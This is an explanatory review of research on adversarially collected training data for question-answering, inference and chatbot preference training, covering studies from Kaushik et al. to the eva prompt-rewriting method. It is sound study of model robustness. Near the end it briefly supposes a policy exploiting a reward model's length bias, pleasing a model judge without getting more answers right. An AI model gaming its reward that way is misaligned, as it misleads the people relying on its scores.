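Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether better results on adversarial tests carry over to other questions. Their 741 question writers all drew on the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. They wrote five questions per passage and marked the words in the passage that answered each one.

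The researchers randomly assigned writers to fool the model BERT, to fool the model ELECTRA, or to write questions without a model. All writers earned $0.75 per passage. The first two groups earned another $0.15 for every question the model got wrong, so a writer who fooled it five times on a passage doubled their pay for that passage.

The study needed a rule for deciding when the model was wrong, since "New York" and "New York City" may both be acceptable answers. It used F1, which measures word overlap by combining the share of the model's words found in the writer's answer with the share of the writer's words found in the model's. "New York" scores 80% against "New York City," and the study counted any answer below 40% as wrong.

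The comparison also held the passages constant. For example, if three of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, the researchers put those three in one training set, three random questions about that passage by the same group in a second, and three by the group without a model in a third. Each set had about 11,300 questions. The researchers did the same for ELECTRA, then trained BERT, ELECTRA and a third model, RoBERTa, on every set, repeating each experiment ten times.

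The table gives some of the results for the sets collected with BERT. The scores are exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the expected one.

| Model trained | Test | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same group | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BioASQ (biomedicine) | 23.5 | 30.3 | 35.1 |
| BERT | SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 42.6 | 51.9 | 56.4 |
| RoBERTa | NewsQA (news articles) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
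| RoBERTa | DROP (adversarial, much arithmetic) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| RoBERTa | Earlier questions that fooled RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |

Training on adversarial data usually improved results on adversarial tests but worsened them on other tests. On 9 of 12 tests from other sources, BERT did significantly better when trained on ordinary questions than on questions that had fooled it. Adversarial data did help RoBERTa on DROP, but people also wrote DROP's questions to fool a model.

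These models had learned from only about 11,000 examples and were far from optimal, so the mix of training tasks could still affect them, even though in theory it doesn't affect an optimal policy that sees everything relevant.

Training on random questions from the adversarial group usually produced better models than training on only the questions that had fooled BERT. On BioASQ, models trained on ordinary questions scored 11.6 points higher than models trained on fooling questions. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT accounts for 6.8 points of this gap, and the other 4.8 points are the difference between ordinary questions and random adversarial ones. These figures are rough, because BERT's score after training on fooling questions had a standard deviation of 6 points across runs.

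Bad labels are a likely cause of the second part. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded a writer's work only if at least 20% of the checked examples were faulty. Selecting the questions that the model got wrong would have raised the share of faulty ones. The questions that fooled the model were also less varied in some ways, so they may have taught the model less even when their labels were right.

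Adding the 23,100 questions that the original models had trained on to the training data reduced the damage. For BERT, the BioASQ gap between training on fooling questions and training on ordinary ones shrank from 11.6 points to 7.1. For RoBERTa, training on a random sample of adversarial questions then gave a slightly better score than training on ordinary ones (45.7 against 43.1).

### How the bonus changed the questions

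Because the assignment was random, any differences between the groups' questions must, apart from chance, come from the model and the bonus. Kaushik and colleagues counted the opening words in validation sets of 1,130 questions each. The ordinary set had 148 questions beginning with "when", compared with 50 in the set that fooled BERT. Questions beginning with "who" were also less common in the set that fooled BERT (159, compared with 220), while those beginning with "what" were more common (587, compared with 416). BERT was probably good at finding dates and people, so writers who noticed this had a reason to ask about something else.

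They also classified 100 questions from each set. Numerical reasoning appeared in 7 of the ordinary questions, 11 of those that had fooled BERT, and 18 of those chosen at random from the adversarial group. This fits the improvement on DROP. It is also a clear case of prompt drift through the wrong mix of topics, since questions about quantities are no more unusual than questions about dates.

Some questions were strange too. One writer asked for the number in the passage that was one digit less than the largest number in it. The instructions prohibited questions about the structure of the passage, and checkers removed most of them, but some stayed in the final data.

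In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan, 2022), three language specialists wrote 100 questions on Dynabench to fool a fixed model, and the platform counted 45 as successes. A person working alone took almost 26 minutes per success. The specialists reported that many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably not helpful in real situations, and they suggested that platforms also score naturalness.

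The writers also ran into problems with the F1 rule. The answer to one question was a sequel to the film *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*. The model named the original film, and the platform marked it correct because most of the words matched. After seeing many incomplete answers like this, the writers began exploiting the model's preference for short answers. For example, they asked for the "full location" of a television show's plot, a reasonable request that they chose because this model tended to leave details out and because of how the platform scored answers. They also tried asking questions the way a five-year-old would.

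### Twenty rounds instead of one

Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of data. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) argues that the benefits might take many rounds to appear, because writers have to find new ways to fool the model each time it improves. The researchers collected 20 rounds of natural language inference data from three groups of writers. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a model that stayed the same, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

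To make this affordable, the researchers used only ten passages. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and at least three other people labelled every statement. The researchers then trained a RoBERTa model on each group's data and tested it on about 1,000 new statements about the same passages. They and five other specialists had written these test statements without a model in the loop, so the test's design did not favour the adversarial groups.

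Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but then its benefits levelled off. By round 20, the model trained with the updated adversary reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. The model trained with the fixed adversary scored between the two.

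The writers who faced an improving model produced more varied and longer statements, averaging 12.1 words compared with 10.1 in the ordinary group. Their labels were also harder to predict from the statement alone. A classifier given the statement without the passage predicted the label correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for ordinary statements. Bonus payments can therefore increase variety if the target model keeps changing. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, the model stayed the same, so writers could keep using whatever worked.

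Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still considered adversarial examples worth the money in the long run, because adding more ordinary examples had stopped helping much. The advantage was smaller when they trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same data. ALBERT scored 85.8% when trained on data collected with the updated adversary and 83.1% when trained on ordinary data, so it made about 16% fewer errors with the adversarial data.

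The improvement was also limited to text similar to the training passages. On HANS, which tests whether models rely too much on matching words, models trained on each of the three groups' data had about the same accuracy. The same was true on a part of MultiNLI drawn from types of text missing from that benchmark's training data. The initial model, trained without the new data, did about as well.

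Wallace and colleagues showed that adversarial data can improve a model on non-adversarial questions about familiar material, but they did not show an improvement on unfamiliar material, where Kaushik and colleagues had found most of the harm. They also had far more data per passage, with about 700 training statements by round 20, compared with about three questions in each of Kaushik and colleagues' BERT sets. A developer with millions of possible topics is closer to Kaushik and colleagues' situation. Wallace and colleagues intended their ten passages as a small-scale model of a much longer effort, but it's unclear how many rounds a broad collection would need before adversarial data gave better results than non-adversarial data.

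### Stronger models in the loop

Writers have to search harder for questions that a better model can't answer. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, measured the effect by collecting questions against three increasingly strong models: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. They kept only questions that the model got wrong, and each set had 10,000 for training. They then trained RoBERTa on each set and on 10,000 ordinary questions about the same passages. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores on three tests.

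| RoBERTa's training data | Ordinary questions (SQuAD) | Real search queries (Natural Questions) | Questions that fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 82.8 | 62.8 | 22.1 |
| Questions that fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 39.9 |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 38.8 |
| Questions that fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 41.0 |

RoBERTa did worse on ordinary questions when it was trained on questions written to fool stronger models. But questions written to fool BiDAF, a much weaker model, gave it nearly all of the improvement on the hardest test and the best score on real search queries. Questions written to fool RoBERTa itself gained only 1.1 more points on the hardest test and lost 7.9 on ordinary questions. Prompts therefore may not have to target the current model's exact weaknesses, because most of the improvement may come from questions that are generally harder.

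Precise targeting worked better when Bartolo and colleagues added the full set of about 87,600 ordinary questions, almost nine for every adversarial one. All three mixtures then scored between 86.5 and 86.7 on ordinary questions, slightly above the 86.3 from ordinary data alone. On the hardest test, the mixture with questions aimed at RoBERTa scored 45.9, against 42.4 for the one with questions aimed at BiDAF. So a developer can benefit from more precise targeting if there is enough ordinary data to go with it.

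Some of the weaknesses that writers found were specific to a single training run. When the researchers retrained RoBERTa on its original data with a different random seed, it gave exactly the right answer to 16% of the test questions that had fooled the first copy. For BERT, the figure was 19%. Writing more questions about these errors may do little to improve the next version of the model. Bartolo and colleagues suggest having people write questions against several models, and Nie and colleagues had already done something similar by switching at random between copies of RoBERTa.

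The questions also became harder for people. One person's answers, scored against the writer's, averaged an F1 of 78.5 on the BiDAF questions and 73.7 on the RoBERTa questions. At least one of three checkers matched the writer's answer on 88% of the BiDAF questions and 83% of the RoBERTa questions. The rest were probably a mix of valid but difficult questions and questions with no clear answer. The two kinds are hard to tell apart, and this gets harder as models approach human ability.

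Bartolo and colleagues also classified 100 questions from each source by the kind of understanding they required. The passage stated the answer almost word for word in 57% of ordinary SQuAD questions and 42% of Natural Questions, but in only 8% of those that fooled BiDAF. Real users ask many easy questions, and a training set built from a model's failures will leave most of them out, even when the model is as weak as BiDAF.

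### Replacing the writer with a generator

Human writers are slow, so *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), another study led by Bartolo, trained a question generator to imitate them. The training data were human questions from *Beat the AI* and 10,000 ordinary ones. The system picked a likely answer from a Wikipedia passage, then wrote a question for it.

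When the generator trained only on adversarial questions, 23 of 30 sampled questions were valid, compared with 28 of 30 when it also trained on ordinary questions. The more complicated questions often looked fine but didn't match the intended answer.

The researchers reduced these errors by having six question-answering models answer every question. They kept the original answer if at least five models agreed with it. Otherwise they replaced it with an answer that at least two models gave, or discarded the question if there was none. This greatly improved the results, although models can agree on a wrong answer, and the method may remove hard questions that most of them get wrong. Training on generated questions alone was still worse than training on human-written data. On the questions that had fooled BERT, models trained on the best filtered set scored 6.6 F1 points lower.

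Generated questions worked better as a supplement to human-written data. The researchers trained RoBERTa first on about 315,000 generated questions and then on the human-written data. This improved results on 9 of 12 tests from other sources, compared with training on the human-written data alone. They also ran a live test in which they randomly assigned people to try to fool one of four models. People succeeded 17.6% of the time against the model trained on ordinary and adversarial human questions, and 8.8% of the time against the model also trained on generated questions. When the researchers added another 1.5 million generated questions about new passages, the success rate rose to 12.3%.

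This generator imitated questions that had fooled earlier models, but it did not measure the weaknesses of the model trained on its questions. The filter also favoured questions on which models agreed. Much of the gain may therefore have come from a large supply of varied, fairly hard questions. The live test had no comparison model trained on an equal number of ordinary generated questions, so it can't show how much the adversarial style contributed.

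*Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) targets a classifier's weaknesses more directly. A language model writes a new statement about a passage to match a given label, and the system keeps the statement only if the current classifier gets it wrong and three other models all assign the intended label. The system then groups the errors by type and learns which types are worth training on. Its reward rises with better validation results and falls with forgetting and with the use of more data. Each retraining run mixes the selected errors with original data.

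The method raised the accuracy of a small RoBERTa model from 75.0% to 81.0% on Adversarial NLI and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MultiNLI. The starting scores are puzzling because a larger RoBERTa model in Nie and colleagues' study scored about 54% on Adversarial NLI and 91% on MultiNLI. The tests or training data presumably differed, so it's hard to know how much of the gain would remain with a stronger starting model. The method does show that language models can take over both the writing and the checking, at least for a task with three possible labels.

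### What carries over to preference data

The first difficulty with open-ended prompts is deciding whether the model has failed. In *Beat the AI*, writers marked the right answer before the model responded, so they couldn't change it later to earn the bonus. A person who asks a chatbot for advice about a difficult landlord has no single right answer to mark. Nie and colleagues were unsure how their method could apply to generated text. Kiela and colleagues suggest asking the writer whether the response is good enough, but a writer who could earn a bonus has a reason to say it isn't. Separate judges would help, as they did in *Adversarial NLI*, though they will disagree more often about advice than about whether a passage supports a statement.

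A chatbot's failures are also harder to train on directly. A question that fools a reading model comes with a correct answer for the model to train on, but a prompt that fools a chatbot doesn't come with a good response. If every sampled response is poor, the resulting preference pairs train the policy to prefer one poor response to another. A person or a stronger model may have to write a good one.

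The damage to ordinary performance may be smaller in current models. BERT and RoBERTa had only a few hundred million parameters and learned their whole question-answering task from the experimental data, whereas a modern policy is already good at most requests before preference training starts. Kaushik and colleagues' results are slight evidence for this. Choosing questions that had fooled BERT over ordinary ones did less harm to RoBERTa, the stronger model, than to BERT on 9 of the 12 outside tests. But there seems to be no equivalent randomized study of prompts for a modern chatbot, so the size of the effect is a guess.

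Bad labels are also likely to be a bigger problem with a better model, because it makes fewer real errors. Each success costs more too. Romero Diaz and colleagues needed 26 minutes for one success. At the $15 an hour that Kaushik and colleagues aimed to pay, that would cost about $6.40, before any checking. Developers who pay people to write prompts for preference collection face the same problem, which gives them a strong reason to automate the search.

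Editing real text is one way to limit the drift. In Dynabench's sentiment project, some writers invented sentences to fool the model, while others edited sentences from real reviews. The editors generally made substantial changes, and their sentences were more linguistically varied than the invented ones. Kaushik and colleagues recommend the same approach for questions. For a chatbot, a writer could start with a real user's prompt and edit it until the model does badly.

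## Training experiments: rewriting the prompts on which sampled responses differ most

A language model can do this editing instead of a person. In eva, a method by Ye and colleagues, a model rewrites the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most in quality, and the policy then trains on the rewritten prompts. The paper first appeared in 2024 as *Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play*, and ICML published it in 2025 as *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. It deals with open-ended requests that have no answer key. It also includes many ablations, runs that remove or change one part of a method, which let readers estimate roughly how much the targeting contributes.

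### The objective

Ordinary preference training keeps the prompts fixed and looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Ye and colleagues let the prompts vary too. Write π_θ for the policy and π_φ for the prompt generator, which gives each prompt x a probability. Their joint objective is to choose φ and θ to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π_φ,θ(x, y) ‖ π_ref(x, y)).

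Here the generator draws a prompt x, the policy draws a response y, and r is the reward. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty splits into two parts:

β × E[KL(π_θ(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x))] + β × KL(π_φ(x) ‖ p_ref(x)).

The first part is the usual penalty on the policy. The second penalizes the generator for moving away from p_ref, an idealized distribution of all the tasks that people might bring to a model. Nobody can write down p_ref, so eva never calculates this term. The closest thing to it in the method is keeping a share of the original prompts in the training set.

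The joint objective would also be a poor guide to weaknesses. For a fixed policy, the generator that maximizes it gives each prompt a probability proportional to p_ref(x) × exp(V(x)/β), where V(x) is the policy's average reward on x minus its own penalty. That favours prompts the policy already answers well. Ye and colleagues therefore switch to a game in which the two players have opposite goals:

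min over π_θ of max over π_φ of E[Regret(x, π_θ)].

This is the minimax regret game from research on mazes, with prompts in place of mazes. It is a bilevel problem because the generator's search for the highest regret is nested inside the policy's attempt to reduce it. However, eva uses a fixed procedure instead of a trained generator, so the equilibrium result explains the design but doesn't guarantee anything about the trained policy.

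### One round of eva

The standard version works offline, which means that it prepares a whole set of prompts and responses before each round of training. Each round has five steps:

1. Estimate: the policy samples six responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and the reward model scores them. The regret estimate for a prompt is the best score minus the worst.
2. Sample: eva draws a quarter of the prompts, with probabilities proportional to their estimates.
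3. Rewrite: a language model rewrites each selected prompt four times.
4. Mix: eva builds a new training set from 80% rewritten prompts and 20% originals, choosing at random within each group.
5. Train: the policy samples six responses to each prompt in the new set. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair, and the policy trains on the pairs with DPO or a similar algorithm.

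The rewriting step uses Evol-Instruct, an existing set of instructions for turning one prompt into others. Some of the instructions make a prompt harder by adding constraints, replacing general terms with specific ones, or requiring more depth or more steps of reasoning. Others produce a new prompt inspired by the old one. For example, if the original is "Suggest a birthday present for my dad," adding constraints might give "Suggest a birthday present for my dad that costs under $30 and fits in hand luggage." Making it more specific might give "Suggest a birthday present for my dad, a retired birdwatcher with bad knees." A new prompt inspired by the original could be "What should I write in a colleague's retirement card?"

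Ye and colleagues also wrote their own versions of these instructions, which tell the rewriter to keep the prompt about the same length, answerable by people, and similar to what a real user would write. Their examples show that the last requirement is hard to meet. One original prompt begins "Write me the code for a distributed transaction manager." The first rewrite asks the model to "craft a suite of syntax" for a transaction coordinator, a phrase few programmers would use. The fourth asks for a flowchart for managing microservices, with the code in Java instead of C#.

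Eva uses the measurement to choose which prompts to rewrite, but the rewriter never sees the policy's responses or their scores, and its instructions are the same whatever the policy got wrong. Ye and colleagues call this the main weakness of the default rewriting method. The offline version also has no data gate. ACCEL, the maze-editing method, tested the learner on each edited level before training on it, but eva trains on a random selection of the rewrites. If a rewrite makes a prompt impossible, the policy will learn to prefer one failed response to another.

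It's also unclear which model rewrote the prompts in the main experiments, because the paper lists both Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Gemma-2-9B among its defaults. If it was Gemini, some of the gain may have come from a stronger model writing the prompts.

### An example with four prompts

The rewards in this table are invented. The "best possible" column shows what an ideal policy would score, which a developer wouldn't know.

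| Prompt | Six rewards | Best possible | True regret | eva's estimate | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate "good morning" into French | 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 8 | 9 | 0.5 | 1 | 10% |
| Plan a week of vegetarian dinners for $40 | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 9 | 3.5 | 5 | 50% |
| Find the bug in this 60-line script | 6, 4, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 5.0 | 4 | 40% |
| Write a 60-letter palindrome about the sea | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 6.0 | 0 | 0% |

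Of the four prompts, eva is most likely to select the dinner plan for rewriting, and it can't select the palindrome. The palindrome has the highest true regret, but its estimated regret is zero because all six attempts are equally bad. An impossible prompt would produce the same six scores, so the scores don't distinguish the two.

Skipping the palindrome makes sense for this round of training, because the policy hasn't produced a good response to learn from. But eva may keep skipping it in later rounds. Having the policy rewrite its own best response might help with hard prompts. Ye and colleagues added this step after sampling, to make the response more helpful and better reasoned, and used the rewrite in place of the original in the preference pair. This raised eva's main result from 60.1% to 61.9%.

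A second version of the estimate subtracts the average reward from the best one, as PAIRED did with its two learners. In the example, this gives 0.5, 2.5, 3 and, for the palindrome, still 0, so the debugging prompt becomes the most likely choice, at 50%. This version gives more weight to prompts where the policy succeeds only occasionally.

If the reward model made random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, even the palindrome's estimated spread would rise to about 1.3 on average, so eva would select it about as often as the French translation.

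### Results on difficult prompts

Ye and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-tuned Google model with 9 billion parameters. They took the prompts from UltraFeedback, a varied collection written mainly by people, and used 10,000 in each round. The reward model was ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters.

Their main test was Arena-Hard, which contains 500 difficult prompts drawn from 200,000 that users sent to a chatbot comparison site. A GPT-4 model compares each response with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the score is the percentage of wins. Gemma started at 41.3%, and one round of DPO on human prompts raised its score to 51.6%. The researchers then ran a second round with either eva or 10,000 new human prompts. They repeated the comparison with three other preference-training algorithms: SPPO, SimPO and ORPO.

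| Algorithm | After one round | Second round with eva | Second round with new human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6 | 60.1 | 59.8 |
| SPPO | 55.7 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| SimPO | 52.3 | 60.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 54.8 | 60.3 | 57.2 |

With DPO, eva did about as well as collecting another 10,000 human prompts. With the other algorithms, it did 1.2 to 6.1 points better. The benefit is clearest for a developer who has run out of human prompts.

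The tables have no error bars, and the paper gives a single random seed. If each Arena-Hard prompt counted as one independent win or loss, the standard error would be about 2.2 points for a score of 60% and about 3.1 points for the difference between two such scores. The actual standard error of the difference is probably somewhat lower, because both models answer the same prompts, but it doesn't include variation between training runs. The choice of test prompts alone couldn't plausibly explain the 8.5-point gain from eva with DPO. The 0.3-point lead over new human prompts is too small to be evidence of a difference.

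The human-prompt baseline was also unstable in longer runs. With 10,000 new human prompts per round, DPO scored 51.6, 59.8 and 61.2 over three rounds. With 20,000 per round, it scored 53.2, 47.0 and 46.8. Doubling the round size lowered the second-round score by 12.8 points, more than eva's whole gain. Ye and colleagues say they didn't have time to search extensively for good settings. Against a better-tuned baseline, eva might have a smaller advantage or none.

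The best baseline at each stage scored close to eva. With 10,000 prompts per round, eva scored 62.0 in the third round and new human prompts scored 61.2. A policy first trained on 60,000 human prompts in a single round scored 58.9. One round of eva then added only 0.7 points, and a second brought the score to 61.9.

Another test, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part conversations that a GPT-4 model rates out of 10. Training with eva raised the average rating from 8.32 to 8.75 for second answers, but only from 9.01 to 9.04 for first answers. One example describes a number that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 10. The first question asks for the remainder when twice that number is divided by 4, and the second asks for the remainder when it is divided by 5 instead. The model trained with eva correctly answered 0 and 3, while the DPO model answered 2 and 1. Ye and colleagues suggest that the rewritten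 prompts resembled follow-up questions, but they don't test this.

### How much of the gain comes from targeting

The 8.5 points combine the effects of a second round of training, rewriting the prompts, and choosing which ones to rewrite. The ablations partly separate these effects. All the runs below start from the same DPO model. The last column gives scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general instructions, after a statistical correction for response length.

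| Second round of training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 55.01 |
| Selected prompts, no rewriting (sampled by spread) | 55.3 | 54.22 |
| Selected prompts, no rewriting (widest spreads only) | 56.1 | 54.11 |
| Rewriting prompts chosen at random | 57.5 | 53.43 |
| Rewriting prompts with narrow spreads | 52.3 | 53.84 |
| Rewriting prompts with high reward variance | 54.8 | 54.58 |
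| Rewriting prompts with high average reward | 58.5 | 55.01 |
| Rewriting prompts with low average reward | 56.7 | 55.04 |
| Rewriting by best minus average | 60.0 | 56.01 |
| eva's default (best minus worst) | 60.1 | 55.35 |

Untargeted rewriting raised the Arena-Hard score to 57.5, which accounts for 5.9 of the 8.5 points gained. Choosing the prompts by reward spread added the other 2.6. So about 70% of the gain came without measuring where the policy was weak.

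Even that 5.9-point gain isn't all due to rewriting, because those runs also had a second round of training. Selection without rewriting gained 3.7 to 4.5 points, apparently with about a quarter as many prompts. These separate gains add up to more than 8.5 points, so they must overlap. Ye and colleagues also trained the policy again on the same prompts, but this didn't match eva's results, so extra training doesn't explain all of eva's gain.

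The inverted signal provides the best evidence for targeting. When eva rewrote mostly prompts with narrow spreads, the score rose by only 0.7 points, compared with 8.5 for wide spreads. The test is unbalanced, however, because weighting prompts by 1/spread makes one with a spread of 0.01 a hundred times as likely to be drawn as one with a spread of 1. Most of the selected prompts therefore probably had nearly identical responses. The result shows that a very bad choice of prompts can waste a round of training, but it is weaker evidence of how much better wide spreads are than a random choice.

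The 2.6-point difference between eva and untargeted rewriting could be chance, but eva also scored higher on the other two benchmarks, by 1.9 points on AlpacaEval and 0.19 on MT-Bench. Targeting probably helped, though one seed isn't enough to say by how much.

The result for reward variance is harder to explain. Variance and spread both measure how much six scores differ, and the standard deviation of any six numbers is between 29% and 50% of their spread. Yet Ye and colleagues report that the two signals are only weakly correlated, and that sampling by variance scored 5.3 points lower on Arena-Hard. Variance grows with the square of the spread, so sampling in proportion to it concentrates on the most extreme prompts, but that shouldn't lower the score so much, since rewriting only the prompts with the widest spreads scored 59.5. Unless they also calculated the variance differently in some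 way, the gap suggests that results vary a lot between runs, which would make the 2.6-point difference even less certain.

A more careful experiment found smaller benefits from selecting prompts. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a filter that uses one pass through a network to choose which existing problems to sample, without rewriting them. The filter helped two of six models, by 1.7 and 0.8 points when both methods used the same number of tokens, and by 1.0 and 0.5 points when they had the same training time. The other four models showed no significant gain. Both gains replicated with new seeds and on unseen problems. The experiment used GRPO on problems, whereas eva used preference training, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that Ye and colleagues' result for selection on one model may not hold for others.

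### A smaller gain on general instructions

On length-controlled AlpacaEval, eva's gain with DPO was only 0.34 points, from 55.01 to 55.35. The benchmark has 805 questions, too few to distinguish a difference that small from zero. The gains with the other algorithms were also small, at 0.28 points with SPPO, 1.56 with SimPO and 2.22 with ORPO.

Longer responses explain part of the contrast with Arena-Hard. Without the length correction, the AlpacaEval score rose by 3.85 points, from 51.68 to 55.53, but most of that gain disappeared with the correction. On Arena-Hard, the average response grew 13%, from 651 to 733 units of length. The reported Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for length, and model judges tend to score long answers higher. Still, length does not explain all 8.5 points. The run with new human prompts produced responses almost as long (718), and its AlpacaEval score also barely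 changed.

The other explanation is that eva mostly improves responses to difficult prompts. AlpacaEval tests general instructions, so a policy may gain little there from training on harder versions of its prompts. Untargeted rewriting lowered the AlpacaEval score by 1.6 points. If that drop is real, targeting helped mainly by preventing it.

### Rewriting during training

In the online version, eva rewrites prompts continually while the policy trains, storing up to 3,200 rewritten prompts in a buffer. At first, the policy trains on human prompts in batches of eight. From each batch, eva takes the four prompts with the highest regret estimates, rewrites each one four times, and adds the results to the buffer. Once the buffer is full, half of each batch comes from the buffer and half from the remaining human prompts. Prompts leave the buffer after the policy has trained on them or when they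 become the oldest. When the human prompts run out, all training comes from the buffer, which by then includes rewrites of rewrites.

The published version of Ye and colleagues' paper compares runs of different lengths. RLOO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others, and OAIF is an online form of DPO.

| Prompts in training | RLOO: Arena-Hard | RLOO: AlpacaEval | OAIF: Arena-Hard | OAIF: AlpacaEval |
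|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 human | 52.6 | 54.23 | 52.1 | 55.15 |
| 10,000 with eva | 57.3 | 55.02 | 55.0 | 55.43 |
| 20,000 with eva | 60.5 | 57.10 | 60.4 | 56.49 |
| 30,000 with eva | 62.4 | 61.04 | 61.7 | 59.09 |
| 60,000 human | 62.7 | 62.91 | not given | not given |

The paper's abstract reports an online gain from 52.6 to 62.4, but the run that scored 62.4 used three times as many training prompts as the other. With equal numbers of prompts, the gain was 4.7 points for RLOO and 2.9 for OAIF. The table has no run with 30,000 human prompts, or with the same 10,000 used three times, so we can't tell from it how much of the remaining improvement came from longer training.

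Even so, starting from 10,000 human prompts, eva came within 0.3 points of a run that used 60,000 on Arena-Hard and within 1.9 on AlpacaEval. This is better evidence for generating prompts than the offline results, because the model improved on general instructions as well as difficult ones and because, going by the stated settings, more than a third of the training used no human prompts.

The exact share of each mixed batch that comes from the buffer seems to matter little. With shares of 25%, 50% and 75%, the 30,000-prompt run scored 61.3, 62.4 and 62.0 respectively on Arena-Hard. Writing eight new prompts instead of four from each selected prompt raised the score from 62.4 to 63.0.

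### How the prompts drifted

Ye and colleagues had a Gemini model rate the complexity and quality of 10,000 prompts from each round on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Prompts | Complexity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.90 | 3.18 |
| After one round | 3.84 | 3.59 |
| After two rounds | 3.92 | 3.63 |
| After three rounds | 3.98 | 3.73 |

The eva paper presents the rise as a sign that its method creates a useful curriculum. But almost all of the increase in complexity came in the first round, and the rewriter had instructions to make prompts more complex. Rewriting randomly chosen prompts would presumably have produced much of the same rise. The quality rating doesn't show whether the prompts are realistic. Its criteria are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and an elaborate request that nobody would send could score well on all six.

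Ye and colleagues also sorted the prompts into eight categories, including writing, roleplay, humanities, mathematics and coding, and found that the share of mathematics and coding grew over the rounds. The regret estimate alone could cause this. In the original data, the category with the lowest average reward also had the widest reward spread, so eva would draw from it more often even if every topic mattered equally to users.

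This probably brought the training set closer to Arena-Hard than to ordinary use. Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult prompts selected from 200,000 real user prompts, so a harder, more technical training set is good preparation for it. The results are consistent with this explanation, with a large gain on Arena-Hard and almost none on AlpacaEval in the offline runs. A comparison of rewriting methods also fits, although the differences could be due to chance. Asking only for more complexity scored 60.6 on Arena-Hard, asking for higher quality scored 58.7, and writing varied new prompts of similar length scored 57.2.

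None of this proves that users would be worse off. People ask chatbots for help with code and mathematics, and they may care most about the requests that models handle badly. To settle the question, judges would have to compare the models' responses, at equal length, on a random sample of ordinary requests.

More mathematics in training didn't clearly make the policy better at mathematics, either. MT-Bench ratings for mathematics, coding and reasoning improved over the rounds. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, accuracy went from 24.56% to 24.26% with DPO and from 24.79% to 25.40% with SPPO. This is weak evidence, because scores that low may partly reflect how the test extracted the models' answers. The results are consistent with the policy learning to write solutions that a model judge prefers without getting more of them right.

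### A fixed reward model and unfamiliar prompts

eva relies on the reward model twice, first to choose the prompts and then to label the responses. Ye and colleagues treat its scores as correct and never update it. They warn that eva can generate prompts unlike those the reward model learned from, and that developers would then need to keep training the reward model too. They list its declining accuracy as one possible reason why eva's gains shrink over successive rounds.

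Random errors in the scores should still leave most pairs correctly labeled, because eva trains only on the highest- and lowest-scoring of six responses. Suppose the true quality of the responses follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each score carries an independent normal error. If the errors also have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring response is better than the bottom-scoring one about 94% of the time. If rewriting the prompts doubles the errors' standard deviation, this falls to about 80%.

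Consistent errors in the reward model are more dangerous. If it scores long answers higher when a prompt is complicated, even when the length doesn't help, the longest of the six responses will tend to score highest. That widens the measured spread in scores, so eva will select such prompts more often, rewrite them into more complicated ones, and train the policy to give even longer answers. Sampling more responses wouldn't help, because it would make an unusually long one more likely. A developer could check for this by having people label a few hundred pairs of responses from each round and measuring whether the reward model's agreement with those labels falls as the prompts change.

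Ye and colleagues tested better reward models but didn't test for this kind of decline. Replacing ArmoRM with a 27-billion-parameter model raised the AlpacaEval score from 55.35 to 56.12 and left Arena-Hard almost unchanged, at 60.3. With SPPO, moving from a 0.4-billion-parameter reward model to an 8-billion-parameter one raised Arena-Hard from 58.9 to 60.2. They conclude that eva benefits from more accurate rewards. But a better reward model would probably improve ordinary preference training too, and they don't report matching runs without eva.

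In slides for their ICML presentation, Ye and colleagues ask what signals other than reward could identify useful prompts. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) also has one model write questions for another to answer, but a third model, the Judge, scores the answers. The answering model's reward is a weighted sum of that score and a smaller reward for putting its answer inside the required tags. A judge can reason about an unfamiliar question before scoring the answer, which a standard reward model doesn't do. The judge can still be wrong, and since the new questions may have no known answers, a developer can't easily find out how often.

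## Training experiments: open-ended requests generated without human prompts

eva needs human prompts to rewrite. Since 2025, several groups have tried to do without them by having a language model write its own requests for emails, explanations, plans and stories, and then training a model on its answers. These tasks have no answer key, so each system also has to produce its own signal of which response is better.

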